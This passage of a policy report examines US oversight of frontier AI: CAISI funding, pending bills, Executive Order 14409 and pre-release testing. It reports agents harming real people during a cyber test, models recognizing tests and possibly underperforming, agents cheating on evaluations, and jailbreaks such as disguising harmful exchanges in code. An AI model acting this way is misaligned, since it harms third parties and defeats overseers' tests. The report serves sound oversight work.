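ARI proposes paying private verifiers from a fund that developers pay into and the regulator administers, so that no verifier is paid directly by the company it examines. ARI would also cap the share of a verifier's revenue that could come from a single developer. The cap could not be very low, because only a handful of developers would be covered. In the final phase, two verifiers would examine each area of risk, one chosen by the developer and one by the government, and a marked difference between their results would prompt a review.

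Anthropic's position is less clear. In July, Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) described Amodei as favoring an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft before they may carry passengers. The agency could block releases from its first day. But a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, and that Politico published on October 16, was more cautious, according to *The Next Web*'s report on the leak. Under the bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and evaluators would need no license. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. It would also have overridden some state laws, in wording that Anthropic admitted was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite.

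The three designs differ most in who bears the burden when the evidence is unclear. Under OpenAI's blueprint, the company can go ahead. Under ARI's, officials can stop the company first but must justify the decision to a judge within days. Under the leaked bill, officials need a judge's approval before they can stop the company, and a government with little access to the model might struggle to gather enough evidence in time.

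### The bills before Congress

| Measure | What it would do | Last reported step |
|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9363 | Put CAISI into law and authorize $20 million a year | The House Science Committee approved it unanimously in June 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | Put existing AI programs into law, move CAISI out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and override state AI laws for three years | Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft in June 2026 |
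| FRONTIER Act | Create a civilian-led federal framework for overseeing frontier AI | Trahan was co-sponsoring the bipartisan bill in August 2026 |
| Senate framework on catastrophic AI risks | Set out a comprehensive federal approach | The top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee presented it in October 2026 |

The first of these is the most modest and has come furthest. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the committee had approved Obernolte's bill. According to Transformer, writing CAISI into law would at least help protect it from political influence and a hostile administration. It might also attract recruits who don't want to join an office that could be shut down. But a statute that only confirms CAISI's present work would not give it access to any models.

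The larger draft by Obernolte and Trahan is more controversial because it would preempt state laws for three years, as Kelley (2026) describes in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. California, New York and Illinois have already passed laws on frontier AI safety. OpenAI favors overriding state laws that cover the same risks once a strong federal system exists, whereas ARI would let states set stricter requirements than the federal minimum. Overriding state laws first would leave a gap if the federal body then proved slow or underfunded.

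Trahan has also made the clearest case in Congress for civilian leadership. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) quotes her as saying that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned." On the October day that the Senate framework appeared, a House Democrat proposed a bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

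None of this had produced a law by the autumn. In September, some House Democrats wanted Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards (CBS News, *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*). In November, lawmakers from both parties formed a caucus to write safety legislation (Wheatley, 2026, *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation*). Bills that have not become law by early January lapse with the old Congress, and their sponsors have to reintroduce them. Democrats then take over the majority (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*). Bills with sponsors from both parties have the best chance of surviving the change, although a president who prefers self-policing could still veto them.

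### The reporting duty of 2023

A president can compel some reporting without a new law. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct industry, and collect information about it, for national defense. The order told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were training, or planned to train, models above a very high threshold of computing power. These companies had to describe their training plans, the security of their model weights and the results of their safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters too.

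The Biden White House said in January 2024 that it had begun to use this power. That September the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly but never finalized it. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, now lists *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* as defunct.

PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) finds the voluntary scheme of June 2026 similar in structure to the 2023 order's reporting requirement. The similarity is limited, because the 2023 order required companies to report on their models but not to hand them over. However, the 2023 order also applied to companies that did not want to take part, which the 2026 scheme cannot do.

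The precedent shows that a president can quickly create a reporting duty and the next president can quickly end it. Companies may also now associate the law with coercion over contracts, because it was one of the measures Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic in February 2026.

Thomas suggests a gentler use of the act, which allows the president to sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors and protect them from antitrust suits. AI developers could use one to start a self-regulatory organization before Congress acts, and submit their testing guidelines to CAISI for approval. The government could then buy only from companies that complied. Such an agreement could solve the antitrust problem the accord leaves open, but it would still depend on the president's goodwill.

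### What the work would cost

CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, as it did in each of the two previous years. That is about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a 2025 memo from the Federation of American Scientists, gives an older estimate of about a tenth. The Institute for Progress puts CAISI's working budget at $15 million, because the center also had a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund to spread over two years.

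Estimates of what it needs vary with the job:

| Source | Amount per year | What it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9363 | $20 million | Roughly the present work |
| Institute for Progress, limited version | $26 million | Basic tests and standards |
| Administration's request for fiscal 2027 | $27 million | Faster testing of frontier systems and more work on Chinese models |
| Institute for Progress, full version | $84 million | All the tasks in the administration's AI Action Plan |
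| Federation of American Scientists | $67–155 million, plus $155–275 million to set up | An enlarged center with its own highly secure computing |
| Representative Obernolte | Close to $100 million | The extra work he expects CAISI to take on |

Obernolte offered an amendment to raise the funding in his own bill to $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew exactly how much CAISI needed. According to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, the committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, would have supported the increase. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, agreed that CAISI could use more money. Neither party seems to oppose an increase in principle, so it is odd that CAISI's annual budget has stayed the same for three years.

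Most of the money would go to staff. The Institute for Progress assumes about $350,000 a year for each technical employee, including overheads. At that rate, $100 million would pay for about 285 people if CAISI spent it on nothing else, compared with 100 people at Thomas's figure of $1 million each. A government center can therefore afford a larger staff if enough good engineers will accept a much lower salary for a few years of public service.

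Computing may cost more than these estimates allow. The institute's full version includes only about $6 million a year for it, which might be enough for short question-and-answer tests but probably not for long trials of AI agents. Developers could lend the computing power, but relying on them would make the center less independent.

Even the higher figures are small compared with the public money at stake. The Institute for Progress calculates that CAISI would have $850 million a year if the United States spent the same share of its government budget on it as Britain spends on its own center.

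### Protecting the body's independence

After the White House removed a director after only four days, the obvious response is to give the director a fixed term. Congress could set a term of, say, six years, longer than any one presidential term, and require the president to explain a dismissal to Congress beforehand. But a fixed term offers less legal protection than it used to. Thomas notes that since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can remove the leaders of independent agencies at will. Presidents have not always followed notice requirements either. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law required.

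A fixed term would still make a dismissal more noticeable. Congress could also designate a senior career scientist at CAISI to take over automatically, so that removing the director would not leave the center run by someone with another full-time job.

The strongest argument for a private self-regulatory organization is that its board is better protected. Thomas would give board members staggered terms of more than four years and let only the board remove them. For this to work, the government must stay out of appointments. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Google cites as a model, is nominally private, but the SEC appoints its members. The Supreme Court treated it as part of the government in 2010, and new SEC leaders pushed out its chair in 2021 and again in 2025.

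To protect the budget, the Federation of American Scientists' memo recommends a five-year authorization and a multi-year appropriation with its own line, so that the department could not quietly spend the money elsewhere. Congress would have to pass both, because an authorization permits spending but does not provide the money. Thomas proposes a levy on companies that sell computing power, with upper and lower limits set by law. This would spread the cost beyond a few developers, and none of them could threaten to stop paying.

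Secure funding does not help if an agency's director refuses to take it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws its budget from the Federal Reserve so that Congress can't withhold it. In February 2025, its acting director told the Federal Reserve that the bureau didn't need the next payment. A statute for CAISI should therefore set a minimum that the director must spend on testing. Where companies contribute, Nguyen and colleagues would tie multi-year funding to multi-year access, including to internal models, so that a company could not quietly withdraw one while continuing the other.

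Conflict-of-interest rules are difficult because the best evaluators often come from the companies they would evaluate. Federal law already bars government employees from working on matters in which they have a financial interest. An engineer from an AI company may own shares that are worth millions and hard to sell while the company is private. CAISI could require recruits to sell what they can, give up control of the rest, and not work on their former employer's models for two years. It could also bar them from negotiating for a job with a developer while they are testing its model, and make them wait a year before accepting one.

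If conflict-of-interest rules are too strict, hardly anyone will apply. There are so few frontier developers that someone barred from working on a former employer's models may miss a large part of the work, and people may never leave the industry if they can't return to it. ARI's proposal to rotate examination teams among developers would help protect independence without shrinking the pool of applicants, since no examiner would spend years with the same company. Thomas would let companies lend experts to the committees that draft rules but keep them out of enforcement, which seems sensible. Nguyen and colleagues want evaluation to become a career of its own, so that fewer people see it as preparation for a job at a developer.

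Regular reports to Congress are the cheapest safeguard. The same memo from the Federation of American Scientists suggests an annual report, a review by the Government Accountability Office after three years, and a separate study of the center's scientific quality by the National Academies. The annual report should cover more than the center's achievements. It could list every frontier model released that year and record whether CAISI had tested it, how long before release the center got access, and how many of its recommendations the developer followed. It should also name whoever decided to withhold a finding or postpone a test. These details would make it harder for officials to quietly put off testing an inconvenient model.

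The report should go to Congress without passing through the White House first. Congress already requires the Consumer Product Safety Commission to send each budget request to Congress and the president at the same time, and it could apply the same rule to CAISI's report. Secret details could go in an annex for members of the relevant committees. The list of models would stay public, so a university laboratory or a rival company could notice if one was missing.

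## Arranging and carrying out tests before release

A public list of tested models would show whether CAISI got access to a model, but not how good the test was. The quality of the test depends largely on what the company and the testers agree on beforehand, such as which version of the model the testers get and how many days they have.

### The agreement

CAISI cannot require developers to share their models, so each test depends on an agreement with the developer. The August 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI covered major new models before and after release. CAISI also planned to work closely with UK AISI to suggest safety improvements to both companies, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*.

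On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's instructions and the AI Action Plan. The agreements allow testing in classified environments. Evaluators from other agencies can take part and regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government specialists that CAISI convenes. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Those evaluations could range from a few days of automated questions to months of work.

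Neither announcement mentions a minimum testing period or any consequence for a company that stops sending models. UK AISI also relies on voluntary cooperation, and in September 2026 Anthropic kept its Mythos 5.1 model out of the institute's pre-release tests, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. The same month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the institute would not get to test new models from OpenAI or Anthropic. A year earlier, both companies had published enthusiastic accounts of working with it.

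A good agreement would specify which models it covers, what access testers get, who in the government may see the results, and how large a change to a model requires another test. Companies will resist fixed test dates because training often runs late, but they could promise testers a minimum number of days with the model before release.

### Choosing the version

A developer saves many versions of a model during training, then adds safeguards and may keep adjusting the system until shortly before launch. If testers get an early version, the company has time to fix the problems they find, but the public may receive something different. A late version is closer to what the public will use but leaves little time for fixes.

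The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has considered doing most of its work on "proxy" models, which resemble the final model and are available earlier. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) described how similar they have to be as an open scientific question. The case for starting early has become stronger since then. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI warns that risks now emerge during development. A reasonable compromise is to measure dangerous capabilities on an early version and test the safeguards on a nearly final one.

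A model will change after its release. The company may connect it to web search, let it handle longer documents or allow customers to train it further, and each of these changes can add abilities that the first test did not cover.

### What each depth of access reveals and hides

The shallowest form of access is an ordinary account. Testers type questions and read the answers, so they learn how the finished product responds to customers. But if the model declines all fifty of their questions about making a toxic chemical, they can't tell whether it lacks the knowledge or would reveal it to someone who found the right wording.

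Testers can settle this question with a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has trained to answer nearly everything. If it gets 45 of the 50 questions right, only the safeguards keep the public from getting the answers. Testing this version doesn't show how strong those safeguards are, so UK AISI also wants the version that has them. It wants to be able to switch protections on and off and to fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen examples) as well. According to NIST, developers frequently provide CAISI with models that have reduced safeguards or none. Anthropic supplied versions with several levels of protection, which let testers develop an attack on the unprotected model and then adapt it to increasingly strong defenses.

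Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. By reading the full text, testers may learn that a model recognized a test, or that it found the right answer and then gave a wrong one. They can also learn why a safeguard failed. OpenAI let UK AISI read the reasoning of its safety monitors, separate models that check conversations for misuse, so testers could see what a monitor had misunderstood. But written reasoning is an imperfect record of how a model reaches its answer, and a harmless-looking transcript doesn't prove that the model is harmless.

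Internal documents mostly save testers time. Anthropic gave the testers the design of its safeguards, a record of known vulnerabilities and its detailed rules on prohibited requests, so they could focus their search. But such documents cover only what the company thought to examine. They also give testers an advantage over most real attackers. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) points out that some of the failures UK AISI found would be much harder for malicious users without such access to discover. This is a fair reason not to treat every finding as an emergency, although a dishonest employee might have the same documents.

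The weights give the deepest access. With a copy on their own computers, testers could modify the model freely, examine its internal calculations and ask secret questions without showing them to the company. They would need a lot of computing power, and each extra copy would give spies another chance to steal the weights. The weights also come without the filters, monitors and account bans that surround a commercial model, so testers with only the weights could not judge the finished product. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic includes the weights in its list of what it gave the two institutes in 2025.

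### Keeping the model and the tests secure

The company is giving testers access to an unannounced product, and the government's questions may reveal which weapons knowledge most worries officials. If the model runs on the company's servers, testers need a guarantee that the company will not record their questions, which it could otherwise also use to train its next model. UK AISI gives each group of staff only the information it needs, and uses separate code names for the company and the test.

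A model can also cause harm during a test. On July 28, 2026, UK AISI gave AI agents a cybersecurity challenge and ran it 122 times across several models. In 10 of the runs, an agent acted against real people and organizations on the internet, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. Agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake online identities to pressure its maintainer into approving it. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for most of the incidents and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the rest. Neither model was on sale in the configuration the institute tested.

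The AI Security Institute had given the agents open internet access and disabled some safety filters. Its *Incident Report* explains that it does this to find out what a misused model could do. A sealed network would have protected the maintainer but might also have hidden the behavior. By October 1 the institute had tightened the security of its tests, though it said that work remained. It had also studied the same kind of attack in simulations and reported that GPT-6 Astra attempted it more often than earlier OpenAI models. Simulations seem the better default, and testers could reserve the real internet for runs that someone watches live and can stop.

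### Running the tests

In 2024 UK AISI described three tiers of testing, which it called a work in progress:

1. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. They cover many subjects but often miss a model's best performance.
2. If these tests suggest a worrying increase in capability, staff spend one to two weeks improving the prompts, inventing new attacks and examining individual answers.
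3. After a large jump or an alarming result, specialists probe the model for several weeks. They may also run an uplift study, which compares people who have the model's help with people who have only existing tools such as internet search.

Run one after another, these tiers would take at least five weeks if "several" means three, which leaves no time for repairs. The institute therefore prepares as much as it can before the model arrives. Staff write down the method and scoring rules, have them reviewed, and draft the report. Setting the rules early also makes it harder to pick a convenient measure once the results are in.

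In late 2024, US AISI and UK AISI, as the two institutes were then called, carried out one of their first joint tests, on OpenAI's o1 model. Their technical report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) describes how they ran trial versions of their tests on practice tasks, looked for technical faults, adjusted the prompts and software, and ran the full set. Some faults remained, and they had to repeat the cycle because the early version of o1 had trouble using software tools and formatting its output. A hurried tester might have mistaken a wrongly formatted command for a lack of hacking ability. The early version also lacked some of the safeguards planned for release.

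In the American part of the cyber test, an agent had to find a hidden piece of text in each of 40 public hacking challenges. It had ten attempts at each, with up to 100 messages per attempt. o1 solved 18 challenges (45 percent) at least once, and the best comparison model solved 14 (35 percent). By the institutes' formula, the standard error of o1's score is about eight percentage points, so chance could explain much of the difference.

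On average, o1 succeeded in 35 percent of its attempts. It succeeded in nearly four out of five attempts at the 18 challenges it solved at least once, and in none of its attempts at the other 22. If all 40 had been equally hard for it, ten attempts at each would have solved almost every one (1 − 0.65¹⁰ is about 99 percent). Giving o1 better tools would probably have helped more than giving it more attempts of the same kind.

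UK AISI tested o1 on 47 challenges, 32 of them private, and got a less favorable result. At the "technical non-expert" level, o1 solved 79 percent of the challenges and the best comparison model solved 90 percent. Both solved 46 percent at the next level up. Specialists from CISA and the NSA read transcripts of the American test to judge how realistic the tasks were. By spring 2026, UK AISI was also using simulations of multi-step attacks, and GPT-5.5 had become the second model to complete one from beginning to end.

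Testers can be more certain that a model can do a task than that it can't. A success sets a lower bound on the model's capabilities, as *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains, but a failure may only mean that nobody found the right prompt or tool. When CAISI tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, the model mostly scored well below human experts on multiple-choice questions about biology research. With access to specialist biology software, it sometimes beat the experts, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*.

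### From a finding to a fix

In July 2025, CAISI examined the security of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. The team found two ordinary software flaws that at first looked useless to an attacker because of OpenAI's other protections. It then combined them with an agent hijacking attack, in which an attacker tricks an agent into following malicious instructions. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker remotely control the computers the agent could use in that session and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in.

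CAISI reported the flaws immediately, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. This is the clearest public example of a government test leading to a repair, but only part of the work took place before release. Early access helped CAISI understand how the system worked, but CAISI attacked the product after OpenAI had released it. With a few more weeks of early access, CAISI might have found the flaws before customers were exposed.

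UK AISI's work with OpenAI on biological misuse began earlier in the development process. From May to August 2025, while OpenAI was preparing ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, the institute attacked prototypes of the company's safeguards, looking for universal jailbreaks, techniques that get past the safeguards on almost any forbidden question. The testers met OpenAI's engineers about once a week and submitted more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI responded by changing the product, improving how it enforced its rules, or retraining the classifiers that detect dangerous requests, and the institute then attacked the safeguards again.

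By the end, the testers needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak, and their attempts set off many warnings. OpenAI had switched off its banning system for the test, but on the live service an attacker who triggered so many warnings would probably lose the account. UK AISI thinks the safeguards became substantially stronger, but OpenAI did not publish success rates from before and after the changes, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

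Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a similar experience with the classifiers that screen conversations for attempts to misuse its models. US and UK government testers found they could get past an early version by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the content, and Anthropic patched the flaw. They also found a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful exchanges in code. Anthropic redesigned the safeguard in response, because a patch would have stopped only that one attack. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) endorses both companies' reports but adds no numbers.

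When testers retest a model after a fix, they should try variations of the prompt that originally got past the safeguard. If they only repeat that prompt, the company can pass by blocking it without redesigning the safeguard. Testers should also check that the model still answers legitimate questions, such as chemistry homework, because a company will soon turn off a safeguard that blocks too many of them.

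### The 30 days in Executive Order 14409

Under the White House order, developers may give the government a covered frontier model up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. These are organizations that receive the model before its general release, partly so that they can protect critical infrastructure. The Federation of American Scientists also reads the order this way, though many reports say that the 30 days are counted back from the public release. If the partners receive the model six weeks before its public release, the government could start testing it 72 days before that release.

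Thirty days is a maximum, so a company that allowed two days would still comply. The order does not require the company to wait for the results.

The unpublished testing framework might set a minimum. Officials were already discussing next steps when the White House completed it in August, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the government in September. In November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the National Cyber Director's office had nevertheless declined to produce key documents.

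Testers can gain some time outside the 30-day period. CAISI's own agreements are separate from the order, so a company can let CAISI start testing earlier. The order also lets developers ask whether a model still under development counts as covered, so the NSA can answer before the 30 days start.

### An illustrative calendar

Suppose a company gives CAISI the full 30 days, and the NSA has already decided that the model is covered. The company plans to release the model to trusted partners on day 30. The middle column below shows a tight but workable plan. The last column shows what happens if the company replaces the model with a better-trained version on day 20.

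| Days | Original plan | If the model changes on day 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Set up access, confirm the version, run practice tasks | As planned |
| 4–8 | Run automated tests on the version without safeguards | As planned |
| 9–17 | Specialists test hacking and biology skills and attack the safeguards | As planned |
| 18–19 | Deliver the findings and agree on priorities | As planned, but the findings describe a model that the company is about to replace |
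| 20–24 | Company fixes the faults; testers run long agent trials | Set up again and repeat the automated tests |
| 25–28 | Retest the fixes with old and new attacks | Repeat the most serious attacks; specialists examine the largest changes in scores |
| 29–30 | Give final advice; company decides | Give provisional advice; company decides |

Testers should report serious findings to the company as soon as they confirm them, so repairs can begin before day 20. Even the original plan leaves no time for an uplift study, so the testers would have to run one on an earlier model.

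After the change, the testers still have their questions, software and library of attacks, but they lose the long agent trials and most of the specialists' work, which was done on a model that nobody will use. They also lose the second round of repairs. If someone discovers on day 27 that the new version can break into a type of industrial controller that the old one could not, the company can only postpone the release or go ahead with a known problem, because it has no time to fix the fault and have the testers check the fix.

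Some changes are less disruptive. If the company only rewords the model's standing instructions, a day of automated tests may be enough. If it trains the model further, testers should rely very little on earlier results. The agreement could restart the testing period after a major change, which would also encourage companies to hand over a stable version from the start. Under the May draft of the order, which reportedly allowed 90 days, the same change would have left 70 days, enough to start testing again.

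The Federation of American Scientists objects to the NSA's double role and would like federally funded research centers to assess the models as well. It concedes that this would take more time, so the proposal would be hard to fit into a 30-day period unless the centers work alongside the government's testers.

### Where tests go wrong

A test that is short or limits computing power tends to underestimate a model. In both joint tests of 2024, the institutes warned that they had limited time, and in the o1 test they spent far less on each task than a human expert would have cost. The AI Security Institute found in 2026 that raising the cap on an agent's computing power changed both its measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks it could solve. A well-funded attacker will not stop after 100 messages, so testers who can't afford longer runs should at least report whether the success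 rate was still rising when they stopped.

Models may also recognize that they are being tested. UK AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw into an isolated environment on its research platform and tried to hide from the agent where it was. The agent still identified the institute, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. A model that can do this might behave well for testers and differently for customers, or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills. Testers can look for signs of this in the model's written reasoning and compare the test results with its behavior after release. They can also make the test more realistic, but this often means giving the model more contact with the real world, which made the July incident possible.

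An agent that cheats on a test gets credit for a skill it may not have, and a company could then delay a harmless model. In July 2026, UK AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. Someone has to read the transcripts to notice cheating, and a large test can produce far more of them than a small team can read. The institute has released software to help with this.

Missing expertise is harder to fix with software. A conventional security team might have dismissed the two ChatGPT Agent flaws as harmless, and a team that knew only machine learning might never have found them. CAISI discovered the attack because its security and machine learning specialists worked together. It can borrow biologists and hackers from other agencies through its taskforce, but its staff is probably too small to run two of these 30-day schedules at once. If two developers finish their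 models in the same month, one will get a much less thorough test.

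## Deciding which models are covered and what follows from a finding

CAISI has a small staff, so it needs a rule for choosing which models to test. It also needs a rule for what happens after a test, because a finding that a model can break into hospital networks might justify anything from a private conversation with the developer to a ban. The US government had not settled either question in June 2026, but that month it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and persuaded OpenAI to limit the release of its next ones.

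### Computing power, measured capability or the developer's own notice

The simplest trigger for a review is the amount of computation used to train a model. Engineers often estimate this as six times the number of parameters (the model's weights) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with a trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. That is just above the threshold of 10²⁶ in both President Biden's 2023 reporting requirement and the draft Great American AI Act. The EU AI Act's threshold is 10²⁵.

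A developer knows this figure before training begins, and outsiders can check it roughly against the size of the data center. But computing power is only loosely related to danger. If a better training method produces the same skills with half the computing, the next model needs 6 × 10²⁵ operations and falls below the American threshold, although it is just as good at hacking. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) adds that further training after the main run can change what a model can do without pushing it over the threshold.

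Deciding coverage by measured capability is closer to what governments worry about. But testers need a finished or nearly finished model, so the developer learns very late whether the scheme applies, and a weak test can miss a dangerous model. Officials also have to choose between an absolute and a relative threshold. An absolute threshold, such as the ability to break into a certain kind of network unaided, will cover most new models once that ability becomes common. A relative threshold, such as "better than anything on the market", misses the second company's model to reach a dangerous level.

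Notice from the developer can come earliest, because its staff may see an alarming result months before anyone else could. But the company with the most to lose from a delay then decides whether to report, and a company that never tests for dangerous capabilities has nothing to report. The EU reduces this problem by tying notice to the computing power used in training. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model as covered even if its provider failed to notify it.

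| Trigger | When the developer knows | What it covers needlessly | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Before training | Large models without dangerous skills | Efficient models; skills from later training |
| Measured capability | After most of the training | Models that cheated on the test | Skills that testers failed to bring out or did not test |
| Developer's notice | As soon as its staff notice something | Very little | Whatever the company overlooks or conceals |

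These triggers work better together. LawAI, a legal research institute, considers computing power an excellent first filter and capability tests a promising complement. De Mooy would also consider major changes after training, how the company releases the model and how many people it reaches. A developer planning a run above 10²⁶ operations might have to tell CAISI, which would test the model in several fields and drop it from the scheme if it found nothing alarming. A smaller model would be covered if its developer or an outside tester found a dangerous skill. This scheme would still cover many harmless models, but most of them would need only a few days of automated tests.

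### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

Section 3 of EO 14409 covers models based on their capability and relies on developers to come forward. According to the text on the White House website, the order gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to set up the scheme in consultation with White House officials and the Commerce Department.

Clause (a) calls for a classified process to measure models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the threshold for a covered frontier model. The NSA's director makes "such a determination" after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA's director and others in the Defense Department. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, is not on this second list. Read literally, the wording means that the director decides only where the threshold lies, but Just Security and most other commentators assume the director also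 decides which models meet it.

The agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), they share the threshold on the same terms, so a company may train a model without knowing whether it will be covered. De Mooy argues that this much secrecy is unnecessary. For decades, export rules stated the encryption key lengths or computer speeds at which they applied, while the government kept its assessment methods secret. The government could likewise publish the kinds of hacking skill that trigger a review and classify only the test questions.

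Under clause (b), developers can choose to ask whether a model still under development is covered. The order sets no deadline for an answer, so a slow agency could delay a launch before the review begins. Reddy, in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, points out that with a secret benchmark, developers can only find out whether a model is covered by asking. They can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days, under rules that protect their trade secrets.

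They can also help the government choose the trusted partners that get the model early. But the order doesn't define "trusted partner" or set an end date for early access, and Just Security warns that the government and a developer could restrict a model to these partners indefinitely. De Mooy counted roughly 100 organizations with access in August and found no published criteria for choosing them. Security firms compete, so a place on the list may be worth a lot of money.

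Under clause (c), nothing "in this section" authorizes a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for new models. That limit applies only to Section 3. Officials can't base a license on that section, but Section 5 preserves the powers that other laws give to agencies, including the Commerce Department's control over exports. Under Section 5, the order also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court. According to Just Security, the president could not lawfully have created a mandatory licensing system without a statute.

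### Models that the scheme leaves out

*US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) describes the finished scheme as tests of hacking capabilities. A model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen would therefore not be covered unless it was also good at hacking. This gap may be smaller for the largest developers, because a model that is very good at one technical subject is often good at others. It matters more for specialized models, such as one trained mainly on biological data.

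Testing one model at a time can also miss what several agents do together. At a conference in August, OpenAI researchers described how agents struggling with security tasks began leaving notes for each other in an internal software repository. According to Nolan, the notes grew into a kind of message board where the agents shared partial exploits and divided up the work. De Mooy wants reviews to cover whole systems of agents, including the tools and data they can reach.

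Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the unpublished framework of August 2026 covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but that it doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". The framework may cover more than hacking, since biological weapons would presumably count as a national security risk. "State-of-the-art" is a relative standard, so a company that matches Mythos 5 in 2027 might avoid a review, even though the same capabilities alarmed officials in 2026.

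The framework leaves out open-weight models and explicitly places no restrictions on them after release. If the aim is to prevent irreversible mistakes, open-weight models need coverage more than closed ones, because a developer can't withdraw them after release.

The framework excludes open models for practical and political reasons. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, and a voluntary American scheme "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer says in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The administration also wants American open models to spread. On the day officials briefed companies on the framework, Cairncross, then National Cyber Director, said he wanted the whole world to prefer them, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide*. Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reports that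 officials told companies they might include open models later. Some smaller developers are not sure they want to be left out, because customers may prefer closed models that appear to have government approval.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026, a week after the president signed the order. The two share an underlying model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only selected partners could use it, for defensive security work. Fable 5 was for the general public and had classifiers that blocked dangerous requests. The US government, UK AISI and private testers had attacked these safeguards in the weeks before the launch, and none had found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

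Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower way past the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their report, and at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a license before any foreign national could use either model, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. The letter threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

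The department had used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a license for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department fairly regularly sends such letters to American companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Those letters normally concern specific customers. This one relied partly on a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but it applied to foreigners from every country.

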